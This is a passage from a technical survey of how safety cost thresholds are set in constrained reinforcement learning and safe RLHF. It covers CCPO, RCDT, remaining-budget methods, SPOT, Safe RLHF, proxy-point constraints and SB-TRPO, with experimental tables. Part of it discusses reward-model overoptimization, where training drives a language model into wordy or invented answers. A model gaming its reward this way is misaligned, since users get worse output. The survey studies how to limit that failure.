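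3. For each threshold the policy should cover, including those at which no agent collected data, the program calculates a target policy

$$\pi^*_d(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s, d)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a \mid d) - \lambda_d\, Q_c(s,a \mid d)}{\eta_d}\right).$$

This target has the same form as the one in FOCOPS, but each threshold d has its own λ and η, which the program finds by solving a small convex problem that contains d.

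4. A single network, with d as an input, learns to imitate all the targets at once.

The input d stays the same throughout an episode, so an agent that has already incurred most of its allowed cost doesn't become more careful unless the state shows how much it has incurred.

Yao and colleagues prove that the critics' errors and the cost violations shrink as the number of training thresholds grows, if those thresholds are evenly spaced across an interval. The proof assumes that z(d) is close to a polynomial in d. The designer has to choose the interval, and the proof covers only thresholds inside it.

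A curve fitted to the best rewards at several thresholds can mislead outside the range of those thresholds. In the running example, the best rewards at d = 20, 40 and 60 are 125, 175 and 210. A quadratic through these points gives 151.9 at d = 30, close to the true value of 150. At d = 5 it gives about 78, which looks plausible even though no policy can meet that threshold.

### Tests at unseen thresholds

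The experiments used simulated robots that either run between two boundaries under a speed limit or circle inside a safe region. Yao and colleagues tested thresholds from 10 to 70 in steps of 5. They defined the violation as the amount by which a run's total cost exceeded the threshold, or zero if it didn't.

The table compares CCPO with two of the four baselines. One is SAC-Lag with the threshold d added to the state. The other trains separate TRPO-Lagrangian policies for d = 20, 40 and 60 and blends the two nearest to the requested threshold. The weights are equal for d = 30, and 1.5 and −0.5 for d = 10. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average violation.

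| Task | CCPO | SAC-Lag with d as input | Blended TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 711 / 0.59 | 774 / 5.32 | 699 / 4.50 |
| Car, circling | 406 / 1.60 | 332 / 12.18 | 461 / 7.84 |
| Drone, circling | 631 / 0.32 | 694 / 13.24 | 381 / 6.55 |
| Drone, running | 459 / 0.23 | 356 / 8.66 | 462 / 47.97 |
| Ant, running | 661 / 3.13 | 616 / 8.47 | 630 / 0.22 |

CCPO had the lowest violation of all five methods on every task except Ant. On Ant, the blended policies violated the threshold far less than CCPO and earned only 5% less reward, although Yao and colleagues write that all the baselines generalise poorly on this task. The factored critics account for much of CCPO's advantage on harder tasks. Without them, its violation on the drone's circling task rose from 0.32 to 8.67 and its reward fell by a third.

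Training more separate policies did not bring the blended baseline's violations down to CCPO's level. With six TRPO-Lagrangian policies, trained at thresholds of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the baseline still had an average violation of 12.49 over four tasks, compared with 0.69 for CCPO with three training thresholds. These averages leave out Ant. With Ant included and three thresholds for each method, CCPO's average would still be much lower, at about 1.2 compared with 13.4 for the baseline.

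These averages can hide failures at low thresholds. A mean violation of 0.59 over thirteen thresholds is negligible if it is spread evenly, but it could also come from a single violation of almost 8 at d = 10, where the agent would incur nearly twice the permitted cost.

For a threshold between two trained ones, the designer could choose at random between the two policies before each run. An equal mixture of policies that cost 20 and 40 meets a threshold of 30 on average, but half of the runs cost 40, so the average violation by the measure above would be 5. A conditioned policy can have a lower violation and a higher reward than the mixture. Below the lowest trained threshold, mixing can't help, and a conditioned policy has to extrapolate.

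### Asking a sequence model for a cost

Offline methods learn from a fixed dataset, without running the agent. A *conditional sequence model* learns to predict the next action in each recorded run, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. At each step, the network receives the recent states and actions, along with the total reward and cost still to come in that run, which are calculated from the record.

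To use the trained model, the designer enters a desired total reward and a desired total cost. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received and the cost incurred from these totals, so a desired cost of 40 becomes 37 once the agent has incurred a cost of 3. The designer can change the threshold without retraining by entering a different total cost.

The designer therefore needs to know what rewards are possible at each cost. In the running example, no policy can meet a request for a reward of 240 at a cost of 45, because the best reward at that cost is 187.5.

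Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when such requests work. Let α be a lower bound on the share of recorded runs from each starting state that have exactly the requested reward and cost. Let H be the number of steps, and ε the largest chance that a step departs from deterministic behaviour. Then the expected reward falls short of the request by at most

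$$C\,\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where C is a constant. Rare combinations have a small α and hence a loose bound. The theorem gives the same bound for cost, but in the same direction: it limits how far the cost can fall *below* the request. A safety guarantee would have to limit how far the cost can rise above it.

A policy can exceed the requested cost when outcomes are random. Suppose the workshop robot can take a narrow aisle, which costs nothing half the time, when it is clear, and 20 otherwise. A detour always costs 5. Only recorded runs through the aisle have a cost of 0, so a model conditioned on a cost of 0 learns to take the aisle every time, at an average cost of 10. Conditioned on a cost of 5, it takes the detour. The stricter target therefore doubles the average cost, even though the dataset contains many runs that cost nothing.

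Imitation also treats the requested cost as a target to hit, whereas a threshold is only an upper limit. Bai and colleagues' method, RCDT, adds three components to correct for this. It gives more weight to recorded runs with high reward and low cost, uses a critic to favour actions with high predicted reward, and penalises predicted cost with a multiplier λ that rises when the cost exceeds a reference level. This reference level and another in the weighting formula stay fixed during training, so the designer still has to choose cost levels in advance, even though the finished policy accepts others.

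### Keeping track of the remaining budget

Brahmanage and Kumar also train offline, but they use the input to rule out actions. Their policy, trained in three stages, receives a remaining budget b that starts near d and changes after every step. The policy can take an action only if the lowest discounted cost return possible after taking it, $Q_C^*(s,a)$, is at most b.

1. The program estimates $Q_C^*$ from the dataset, ignoring reward.
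2. It attaches a random budget to each recorded action, between $Q_C^*(s,a)$ and the ceiling $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and calculates the budget for the next step.
3. An ordinary offline algorithm maximises reward on the extended data, with b as part of the state.

In a deterministic environment, the next budget is

$$b' = \frac{b - c}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by γ expresses the remainder in the units of the next step, since later costs count for less. In the running example with d = 45, an agent can use its remaining budget b to decide when to switch from fast to slow. It goes fast for 206 steps, until b falls just below the 10.4 that another fast step requires, and then goes slow for ever. It earns about 187.4, almost as much as the best random mixture, without randomising.

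Chance breaks this rule. Let the workshop robot start with a budget of 10 and ignore discounting. The aisle is allowed, because its expected cost is 10. If the aisle turns out to be crowded, the robot needs 20 to get through but still has a budget of 10, so no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use a "soft" update for random environments:

$$b' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{b - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma},$$

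where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the next state. The robot's budget becomes 20 if the aisle is crowded and 0 if it is clear, which averages 10. They prove that the expected cost then stays within d, provided that d is at least the average of $V_C^*$ over the starting states. The price is that b no longer caps the cost of a single run. A sequence model would subtract the 20 and continue with a cost request of −10, which no recorded run can match.

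The threshold d only has to be feasible. The method estimates the quantity needed to check this, so a designer can compare d with the estimate before training the reward-maximising policy, a step that CCPO and RCDT lack.

A designer can calculate the upper end of the budget interval from the cost function alone, but sampling budgets all the way up to it can make training inefficient. With a cost of 0 or 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the upper end is 100, while a limit of 80 on the total cost of a 1,000-step episode is equivalent to a discounted budget of about 8. More than 90% of budgets drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 would exceed 8. A designer who also knew the unconstrained policy's cost could draw budgets from the range where they change behaviour.

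### What a dataset reveals about costs

Both offline studies use the DSRL benchmark, with thresholds of 20, 40 and 80 on some tasks and 10, 20 and 40 on others. Scores are averages over the three thresholds. A cost score of 1 means the agent's cost equaled the threshold, and the reward scale runs from the lowest to the highest return in the dataset.

Brahmanage and Kumar's method had an average cost below 1 on all 38 tasks. As the table shows, RCDT's average cost exceeded 1 on five of 34 tasks.

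| Task | Reward, RCDT | Cost, RCDT | Reward, remaining budget | Cost, remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching goals (level 2) | 0.61 | 1.78 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Car, reaching goals (level 2) | 0.48 | 1.62 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Car, circling (level 1) | 0.57 | 2.14 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Car, circling (level 2) | 0.62 | 2.46 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Ant, circling | 0.45 | 1.19 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Infeasible thresholds probably don't explain RCDT's violations, since another policy learned from the same benchmark data had a much lower cost. However, neither set of averages establishes safety at the strictest threshold. Costs of 28, 20 and 40 at thresholds of 20, 40 and 80 would average 0.8 on this scale, even though the agent would have exceeded the first threshold by 40%. Costs can also vary widely. On one button-pressing task, the remaining-budget method's cost averaged 0.79 with a standard deviation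 of 2.10.

Bai and colleagues tested how much the recorded runs matter by removing the 40% of runs with the highest returns from several datasets and training again. On HalfCheetah, the cost of a plain conditional sequence model rose from 0.04 to 1.64, and RCDT's rose from 0.08 to 0.75. On Hopper, RCDT's reward fell from 0.80 to 0.46. The robots and thresholds were the same, so removing the runs changed the evidence about the achievable cost range but not the range itself.

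Records can make the lower end of the cost range look too high or too low. If everyone who produced the data behaved recklessly, even the lowest-cost recorded policy may have a far higher cost than necessary. But a single low-cost run doesn't prove that a low-cost policy exists, as the workshop aisle example shows. The average cost of one policy over many runs is better evidence, if the dataset identifies which policy produced each run.

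Estimates of the minimum also depend on settings that a designer with only a dataset can't easily check. The cost expectile in Brahmanage and Kumar's method controls how strongly the estimate favours the lowest-cost recorded outcomes. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the average cost of a running ball from 0.07 to 3.09. The same change lowered a running drone's cost from 0.54 to 0.11 and its reward from 0.58 to 0.16. Stopping the cost critic's training early had only a minor effect, but the expectile results show that the method's safety on all 38 tasks partly reflects well-chosen settings.

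### Choosing a point on the curve

Once a conditioned policy has been trained, the designer can trace its reward–cost curve using only evaluation runs. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 training runs to trace the curve for a single task. The designer can also correct for a policy that misses its thresholds. If entering a threshold of 10 produces a measured cost of 14 and entering 6 produces 9, a designer who wants a cost of at most 10 can enter 6.

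If the measured cost stops falling as the input falls at the low end of the curve, the designer has found the lowest cost this policy attains, although a better policy might go lower. If the cost and reward stop rising as the input rises at the high end, the threshold has probably become slack. Outside the range of trained thresholds, though, a flat stretch could equally mean that the network never learned to respond to such inputs.

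Tracing the curve requires running the agent at its loosest thresholds as well as its strictest, so this benefit largely depends on having a simulator. Brahmanage and Kumar tested their ship policies in a simulator where the other vessels replay recorded voyages and don't react to the agent. A curve measured there could be wrong in real traffic, where other captains would give way or change course. Also, after only a few runs at each threshold, the best-looking point is likely to be one whose measured cost was low by luck, so it should be measured again with fresh runs.

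An accurate curve still doesn't determine which point is safe. In the running example, an extra unit of cost adds 2.5 units of reward below d = 50 and only 1 above it, so 50 is a natural choice for someone weighing reward against cost. But if each unit of cost is an injury, the bend in the curve doesn't justify accepting 50 of them. A person has to decide how many are acceptable, or the limit has to be estimated from people's responses.

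The ship experiments required a judgement of this kind. In the most congested fifth of scenarios, human captains were within 555 metres of another vessel 30% of the time. The remaining-budget policy reduced this to 26% and reached its destination in 88% of runs. CAPS, a competing method, reduced it to 23% but arrived in only 73% of runs, and LSPC, another, reduced it to 17% but arrived in only 23%. Brahmanage and Kumar note that such an encounter doesn't necessarily mean a collision was imminent. Whether 26% is acceptable depends on how often these encounters end in collisions, which none of the figures measure.

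## Thresholds and costs inferred from noisy signals and human judgements

A safety limit can apply even when no one has given the agent a number for it. For example, a vehicle that crosses a border must obey speed limits its designers never entered, and people who watch a robot can often tell that a run was unsafe without knowing how much cost they would accept. Some methods estimate the threshold from signals in the environment, while others learn both the cost and the threshold from human judgements.

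### A threshold that the agent has to estimate

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study CMDPs with *stochastic thresholds*. At each step the agent observes a reward, a cost and a third, noisy signal, and the threshold is the expected sum of these signals over an episode. (They require a safety score to stay above its threshold, which is the same as keeping a cost below one with the signs reversed.)

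In an undiscounted, 100-step version of the slow, fast and sprint example, the costs are still 10, 50 and 90. If the signals average 0.45 per step, the threshold is 45, but the agent has to discover this.

Their algorithm, SPOT, repeats the following steps in every episode.

1. For each combination of step, state and action, it averages the signals from recent episodes.
2. It calculates a margin of error for each average, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The pessimistic variant tightens the threshold by this margin, and the optimistic variant loosens it.
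3. It estimates the reward and cost of the current policy, shifts the policy towards better actions, and raises λ if the cost exceeds the adjusted threshold.
4. The agent runs an episode, which supplies new data.

Suppose the margin has shrunk to 0.05 per step, so that the pessimistic threshold is 40 and the optimistic one is 50. The best policy earns 175 under the pessimistic threshold. Under the optimistic one it earns 200 but exceeds the true threshold by 5. An agent that knew the true threshold would earn 187.5. Zuo and He also suggest blending the two variants, with a weight the designer chooses.

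"Recent" means the latest share w of all episodes so far, so the window grows during training. If the threshold changes after episode 1,000 and w is 1/4, the window contains only new signals by episode 1,333, when three quarters of the full history would still predate the change. However, a shorter window discards data. One term in the pessimistic variant's regret bound is proportional to 1/√w, so it is twice as large at w = 1/4 as with the full history.

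With high probability, both regret and total violation grow as √T over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the total violation. Zuo and He point out that algorithms with known thresholds have bounds of the same order. This makes sense because subtracting each signal from the cost of the same step gives an ordinary CMDP with noisy costs and a threshold of zero.

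The margins can be very wide. The theory allows a single signal to be as large as the number of steps, which is 100 here. At 95% confidence, the margin for a step would still be about 0.95 after an agent had taken the same action at that step in a million episodes. Margins of this size at every step add up to 95 over the episode, which is wider than the achievable cost range. If the designer knew that signals lie between 0 and 1, the same kind of bound would be 100 times tighter, so knowing the threshold's scale helps even when its value is unknown.

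The analysis also assumes that some policy is strictly feasible under the adjusted threshold. Taken literally, this assumption fails for the pessimistic variant early in training, when the margin equals or exceeds the largest possible signal. The adjusted threshold is then zero or less, and no policy can have a cost below that. SPOT also caps λ at a value that depends on the Slater gap, so the designer still has to know something about the achievable cost range.

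The designer doesn't have to know the threshold but must provide unbiased readings of it, which may be harder. A camera that sometimes misreads speed-limit signs provides something like these readings. Zuo and He also mention choosing doses for a new drug, but a patient's reaction is evidence of how much harm a dose causes, not of how much harm the trial should accept. The algorithm counts visits to each state, so it needs a finite number of states, and Zuo and He place deep reinforcement learning outside the scope of their work.

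### What comparisons leave undetermined

People find it easier to compare two outcomes than to put a number on either. The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*. For two answers y and y′ to the same question x, it sets the probability that a person judges y the more harmful to

$$\Pr(y \text{ worse than } y') = \sigma\big(C(x,y) - C(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

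where C is the learned cost. A program adjusts C until the judgements that people made become as likely as possible.

This formula depends only on the difference between two costs, so adding a constant to every cost doesn't change its predictions. Suppose one model gives three answers costs of −2, 0 and 3, and another gives them 98, 100 and 103. Both fit the data equally well, and both predict that people will judge the third answer worse than the second about 95% of the time. But with a threshold of 10, every policy that chooses among these answers is feasible under the first model and none is under the second. A threshold on such a model is therefore meaningful only if at least one point on the cost scale is fixed.

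The problem is worse with language models because people compare answers to the same question. Adding a different constant to the costs for each question would not affect the fit, so two cost models may match on every comparison but differ on which questions lead to harmful answers.

Training programs sometimes penalise the square of each score, which selects one constant but pulls zero towards the middle of the training answers, regardless of how harmful they were.

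A fixed penalty weight λ avoids this problem, because adding k to every answer's cost lowers $J_r - \lambda J_c$ by λk for every policy and leaves the best policy unchanged. Comparisons alone are therefore enough to make a model less harmful, but not to determine whether its level of harm is acceptable.

### Anchoring zero with safety labels

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set the zero point of the cost by asking people a second question. Their method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Each answer is an episode, and its reward and cost are assigned at the last word.

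Crowdworkers first label each answer as safe or harmful, checking it against 14 categories such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime. They then rank answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two made the judgements more consistent, with crowdworkers agreeing on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

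The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels together. For each answer, its training loss includes the term

$$-\log \sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big),$$

where s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. This pushes harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret the term as a comparison with an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary, whose cost is 0. An answer with a cost of 0 has an even chance of being labelled harmful, and one with a cost of −3 has a chance of about 5%.

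Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most 0. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead and adjust λ during training, as in other Lagrangian methods.

Dai and colleagues still had to choose a threshold after fixing the zero point of the cost scale. They used 0 in the first of three rounds of training and −3 in the other two. One reason to go below zero is that a threshold of 0 is a weak constraint. The initial model, Alpaca-7B, gave answers that were split almost evenly between positive and negative costs. If those costs were also roughly symmetric around zero, their average was already close to 0 before any safety training. The lower end of the cost range is easier to reach than in robotics because a language model can refuse to answer, but a designer still has to check the cost model's scores to know whether −3 is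 strict.

After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, compared with 53.08% for Alpaca-7B. Many of the test questions were designed to provoke harmful answers, so neither figure estimates the rate in everyday use. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. On the usual Elo scale, its ratings correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

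The drop in harm can't be credited to the threshold alone. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues also collected new preference data, retrained the reward and cost models, and added questions that researchers had written to break the previous version. A more direct test compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. High and low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. Using the output of a safety classifier as the cost, without the rankings, reduced harm much less. The rankings therefore give the agent information about which answers are worse, in addition to the zero point that the labels fix.

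With this method, the designer does not need to know the range of an arbitrary score, but the labelling requires a lot of human labour. Dai and colleagues kept 70 of about 200 candidate annotators and checked at least 10% of each batch of labels. They rejected batches in which they agreed with fewer than 90% of the labels.

### Criticism and successors

A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. If 80% of answers have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of 5, the average is −3, so a model that gives a clearly harmful answer one time in five meets the threshold from the later rounds. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". The problem is worse here than with indicator costs, where a safe step costs 0 and so can't reduce the total.

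Several later methods change the form of the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and RAD (2026) compares whole cost distributions. These changes address the problem of low costs offsetting high ones more directly than lowering the threshold does.

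Other work mainly changes how training enforces the constraint. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. LARA, proposed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original scheme, including its multiplier rule, to models that also process images. None of these changes determines which threshold a designer should choose on a learned cost scale.

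### Thresholds where a reward model stops being useful

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses thresholds to keep training from over-optimizing a reward model, which only approximates what people want. As training raises the reward model's score, the quality of the text at first improves, but beyond some point it gets worse, for example because answers become wordy or contain invented facts. The paper calls the score at which quality starts to fall the *proxy point* and uses it as the threshold.

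They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model, which had to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the line matches the one in the original conversation. The other, the intent score, measures whether it has the same purpose, such as asking a question. For the independent evaluation, they used an average of several other measures of text quality and diversity instead of human ratings.

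To find the proxy points, Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents on one reward at a time, without constraints, and tracked the evaluation score, which rose and then fell in both cases. These runs resemble the unconstrained runs that researchers use to calibrate speed limits, but here the threshold is the point where the evaluation score peaks, so nobody has to choose a fraction such as one half.

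With two rewards, the individual proxy points can be misleading because improving one reward also affects the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface to the evaluation as a function of both scores and took its highest point, which differed from the pair of individual proxy points. No single run had reached this combination of scores, and possibly no policy can. In that case, a constraint that requires both scores is infeasible.

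Fitting the surface takes several training runs. A second method needs only one run, during which it periodically evaluates the model and uses a gradient-free optimisation algorithm to propose the next pair of thresholds.

One way to use the thresholds is to maximise both rewards but cap each at its proxy point, so the same score acts as both reward and cost. Another is to keep the model as close as possible to its original behaviour while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. If this is an "at least" constraint, its multiplier can fall to zero once the score reaches the point, and the score may then drift past it as the other reward improves. An equality constraint prevents this because its multiplier can turn negative and push the score back down.

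Moskovitz and colleagues report that constraints improved the evaluation score. Since the same kind of score determined the thresholds, this result shows that the method can optimise a chosen evaluation, but it is weaker evidence about whether people would prefer the text. The designer no longer has to guess a sensible range for each reward, but needs an evaluation reliable enough to locate the peak. The threshold will not account for any harm that the evaluation doesn't measure.

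*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single learned reward model. It repeated the search for the proxy point several times against a "gold" model that stood in for human judgement, and used the most conservative result. The arbitrary zero of a learned reward doesn't matter here, because the proxy point and the training scores come from the same model. But retraining the reward model can shift its scores, which would make the old threshold meaningless.

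### Learning a cost and its boundary for robots

Li and colleagues, whose test of a uniform threshold appeared earlier, developed PbCRL, which applies the idea of Safe RLHF mainly to robots. People would compare two runs and label each one safe or unsafe. The program learns a cost for every step so that the total is below 0 for safe runs and above 0 for unsafe ones. A Lagrangian method then trains the agent to keep the average learned cost at or below 0, so nobody has to state the true threshold.

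Li and colleagues argue that the standard Bradley–Terry model gets the average cost wrong even if it ranks and classifies every run correctly. In robotics, one accident often leads to others, so a few runs have very high costs. Suppose the true threshold is 25, nine runs cost 10 each and one costs 200. The average is 29, which is above the threshold. The model could give the nine safe runs a learned cost of −3 and the unsafe one 5. All ten are on the correct side of zero, but their average is −2.2, so the agent appears to satisfy the constraint.

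Their remedy is a *dead zone* of width δ above zero, which changes the loss for an unsafe run from $-\log\sigma(C)$ to $-\log\sigma(C-\delta)$. They prove that this gives unsafe runs higher learned costs than the standard loss does, which they describe as a heavier tail, but they don't prove that the learned costs match the true ones. In the example, a dead zone of 1 might raise the unsafe run's cost from 5 to 6, but the average would still be negative, at −2.1. The dead zone helps more when unsafe runs are common.

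During the agent's training, the program adjusts δ so that the share of runs with a positive learned cost matches the share that people label unsafe. This can correct a misplaced boundary. But in the example both shares are already 10%, so the adjustment would leave δ unchanged even though the average is far too low. Another term in the loss rewards variation among the learned costs, to give the agent a clearer signal. Without it, the final return on the Goal task was 20.7 instead of 23.4.

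The robot experiments used 20,000 queries per task, 18,000 of them before the agent's training began. A program, rather than people, answered the queries using the true cost and threshold. The table compares PbCRL with PPO-Lag, which received the true cost, and with the standard Bradley–Terry version. Each cell gives the return and then the true cost.

| Task | Threshold | PPO-Lag, true cost | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry |
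|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,367 / 4.66 | 2,494 / 5.58 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,659 / 4.62 | 2,807 / 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,247 / 4.85 | 5,948 / 5.89 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 / 20.70 | 23.41 / 18.50 | 24.26 / 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 / 36.17 | 3.20 / 34.86 | 4.09 / 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 / 38.25 | 8.73 / 37.51 | 9.01 / 50.78 |

PbCRL's mean cost was within the threshold on all six tasks. Its return was at least 87% of PPO-Lag's on every task except Push, where it was 67%. The standard version exceeded the threshold on five tasks, by 27% on Button. On the sixth, Walker2d, it stayed within the threshold and had a higher return than PbCRL.

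The standard version's learned cost on Button averaged −0.51, which satisfies the learned constraint, so a designer who saw only the learned cost would not have noticed the violation. Its cost model also classified runs slightly more accurately than PbCRL's, 82% compared with 80%. High accuracy on labelled runs is therefore poor evidence that an agent meets the true threshold.

A small test on language models gave similar but weaker results. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the Safe RLHF data and used another language model as the judge. PbCRL won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons and Safe RLHF won 76.5%, but their average learned costs were almost the same (−3.03 and −2.97).

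The robot tests make labelling look easier than it would be in practice, because the 18,000 initial queries used runs by a PPO-Lag agent, which can't be trained without the true cost. A designer who doesn't know that cost would have to collect runs from somewhere else, perhaps with few near the boundary. Li and colleagues also used the true cost to find that δ = 1 worked better than 0, 0.1 or 2, since they based this partly on comparing the learned costs with the true ones.

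They acknowledge that the method assumes feedback without errors. On Button, the simulated labeller always called a run with a cost of 39 safe and one with a cost of 41 unsafe, a distinction that few people could make after watching 1,000 steps. Random mistakes would compress the learned costs. If people mislabel 10% of runs, even an obviously unsafe run is labelled unsafe only 90% of the time, and the label loss without a dead zone is lowest when the run's learned cost is about 2.2, however bad the run was. The average cost, already underestimated, would then be underestimated further. Mistakes in one direction would also move the boundary between safe and unsafe. If labellers overlook some collisions, they will call runs safe that exceed the intended threshold, and the agent will learn to meet the looser limit while its learned cost stays at zero.

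## Safety formulations without a positive cost budget

A designer who can't justify any positive threshold can require a cost of exactly zero. The designer can also keep the agent in states from which it can avoid harm indefinitely, penalise unsafe states so heavily that entering them is never worthwhile, or set how strongly each objective influences learning. These approaches remove the need to choose a cost threshold before training, but they require other knowledge, and some costs can't or shouldn't be zero.

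### Requiring zero cost

*SB-TRPO* argues that a positive cost threshold allows some unsafe events by design, which makes no sense if every such event is a catastrophe. It also argues that setting such a threshold confuses what the designer wants with what the algorithm needs in order to learn. The cost required for learning to progress varied between tasks for reasons unrelated to how much harm is acceptable. It was around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 when the Point robot pushed a box, and well below 1 on tasks with speed limits.

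Requiring $J_c(\pi) = 0$ removes the need to choose a cost threshold. Because costs are never negative, an expected total cost of zero means that the agent takes an unsafe step with probability zero, so safe runs can't offset unsafe ones.

Existing algorithms work poorly when d = 0. No policy has a cost below zero, so no policy is strictly feasible and the Slater gap gives no bound on λ. In a Lagrangian method, λ can never decrease, because the measured cost never falls below the threshold. CPO ignores reward whenever it can't reach the threshold in one update, which can stop it from learning the task.

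Suppose a robot can enter a storeroom, where turning left hits a shelf and turning right earns a reward. At first it enters half the time and, once inside, turns left half the time. The best policy always enters and turns right. But CPO never makes the robot enter more often, because every extra visit adds cost as long as the robot might still turn left. Its reward therefore never exceeds half the maximum. *SB-TRPO* proves this for a small problem of the same kind.

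The paper's own method requires each update to achieve only part of the possible reduction in cost. Let c* be the lowest cost return of any policy in the trust region. The next policy is the one in that region with the highest reward return that satisfies

$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c^*\big).$$

The designer chooses a *safety bias* β between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 20, c* is 16 and β is 0.75, the new cost must be at most 17. Setting β to 1 reproduces CPO. With a lower β, the robot can reduce its cost mainly by learning to turn right, without having to stay out of the storeroom. In finite problems, exact updates of this kind converge to the lowest achievable cost and, if β is below 1, to the highest reward available at that cost.

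For a neural network, the program calculates one step that increases reward as much as possible and another that reduces cost as much as possible. It then takes a weighted average of the two, giving the cost step the smallest weight that achieves the required reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. With β = 0.75, the required reduction is 3, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6. Changing the units of cost multiplies all three cost changes by the same factor, so the weight stays the same.

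The experiments compared SB-TRPO, at β = 0.75, with ten earlier algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. All ten had a threshold of 0. The table shows five of the tasks and three of the earlier algorithms. Each cell gives the average return, counting any episode with a violation as 0, followed by the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
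| Car, circling | 7.5 / 99% | 0.96 / 99% | 11 / 81% | 8.1 / 96% |
| Point, pushing a box | 0.33 / 79% | −1.2 / 77% | −0.49 / 78% | −0.2 / 66% |
| Point, reaching goals | 1.6 / 68% | −1.3 / 86% | 0.09 / 79% | 2.2 / 34% |
| Hopper, speed limit | 860 / 100% | 880 / 100% | 72 / 60% | 970 / 100% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 48 / 98% | −3.8 / 99% | 1.3 / 33% | 15 / 88% |

CPO's return was negative on five of the seven tasks. In videos of a car that had to reach goals, the CPO agent avoided the whole area containing the goals and hazards. SB-TRPO had a positive return on every task, which supports the argument against ignoring reward during recovery.

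On the Point robot's goal task, almost a third of SB-TRPO's episodes contained a violation, and the average cost was 18. The agent would still count as safe under the usual benchmark threshold of 25. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and *SB-TRPO* recommends adding other safeguards at deployment.

Four of the earlier algorithms also ran with a threshold of 15. *SB-TRPO* reports that on the easier tasks this made them much less safe without substantially improving reward. But reward did improve substantially on the circling task, where CPO's return rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and that of its variant C-TRPO from 0.54 to 11, although their shares of safe episodes fell to 54% and 69%. On the Point goal task, C-TRPO with a threshold of 15 had a return of 1.2 and 66% safe episodes, close to SB-TRPO's results. Measuring safety by the share of safe episodes also favours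 SB-TRPO, which aims for zero cost, because an agent that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode easily meets a threshold of 15 but has no safe episodes.

The safety bias β has some of the faults of a threshold. In theory, every β below 1 leads to the same final cost and reward, but in the experiments, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 steadily made the agent safer and lowered its reward. The effect of β also depended on how the program estimated advantages. When a car had to reach goals, β = 0.75 gave 66% safe episodes without critics and 40% with them. Increasing β to 0.8 in the version with critics raised the share to 62%. The designer can choose β without knowing the scale of the costs, but can't tell from β how safe the agent will be.

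The designer also needs to know whether zero cost is attainable. In the slow, fast and sprint example it isn't, and exact updates would converge to always going slow, at a cost of 10. Lexicographic ordering with a threshold that is too low gives the same result.

### Staying where harm is avoidable

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that cost thresholds often need a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. They add that designers usually choose a positive threshold, which is incompatible with a constraint that must hold in every state. Their method, RESPO, estimates the states from which the agent can permanently avoid violations.

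A state can be safe now even though a future failure is already unavoidable. A car that is 20 metres from a wall and needs 30 metres to stop has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. Control engineers use *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis* to find the states from which a system can stay safe. The classic form requires a known model of the system and a calculation on a grid, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows.

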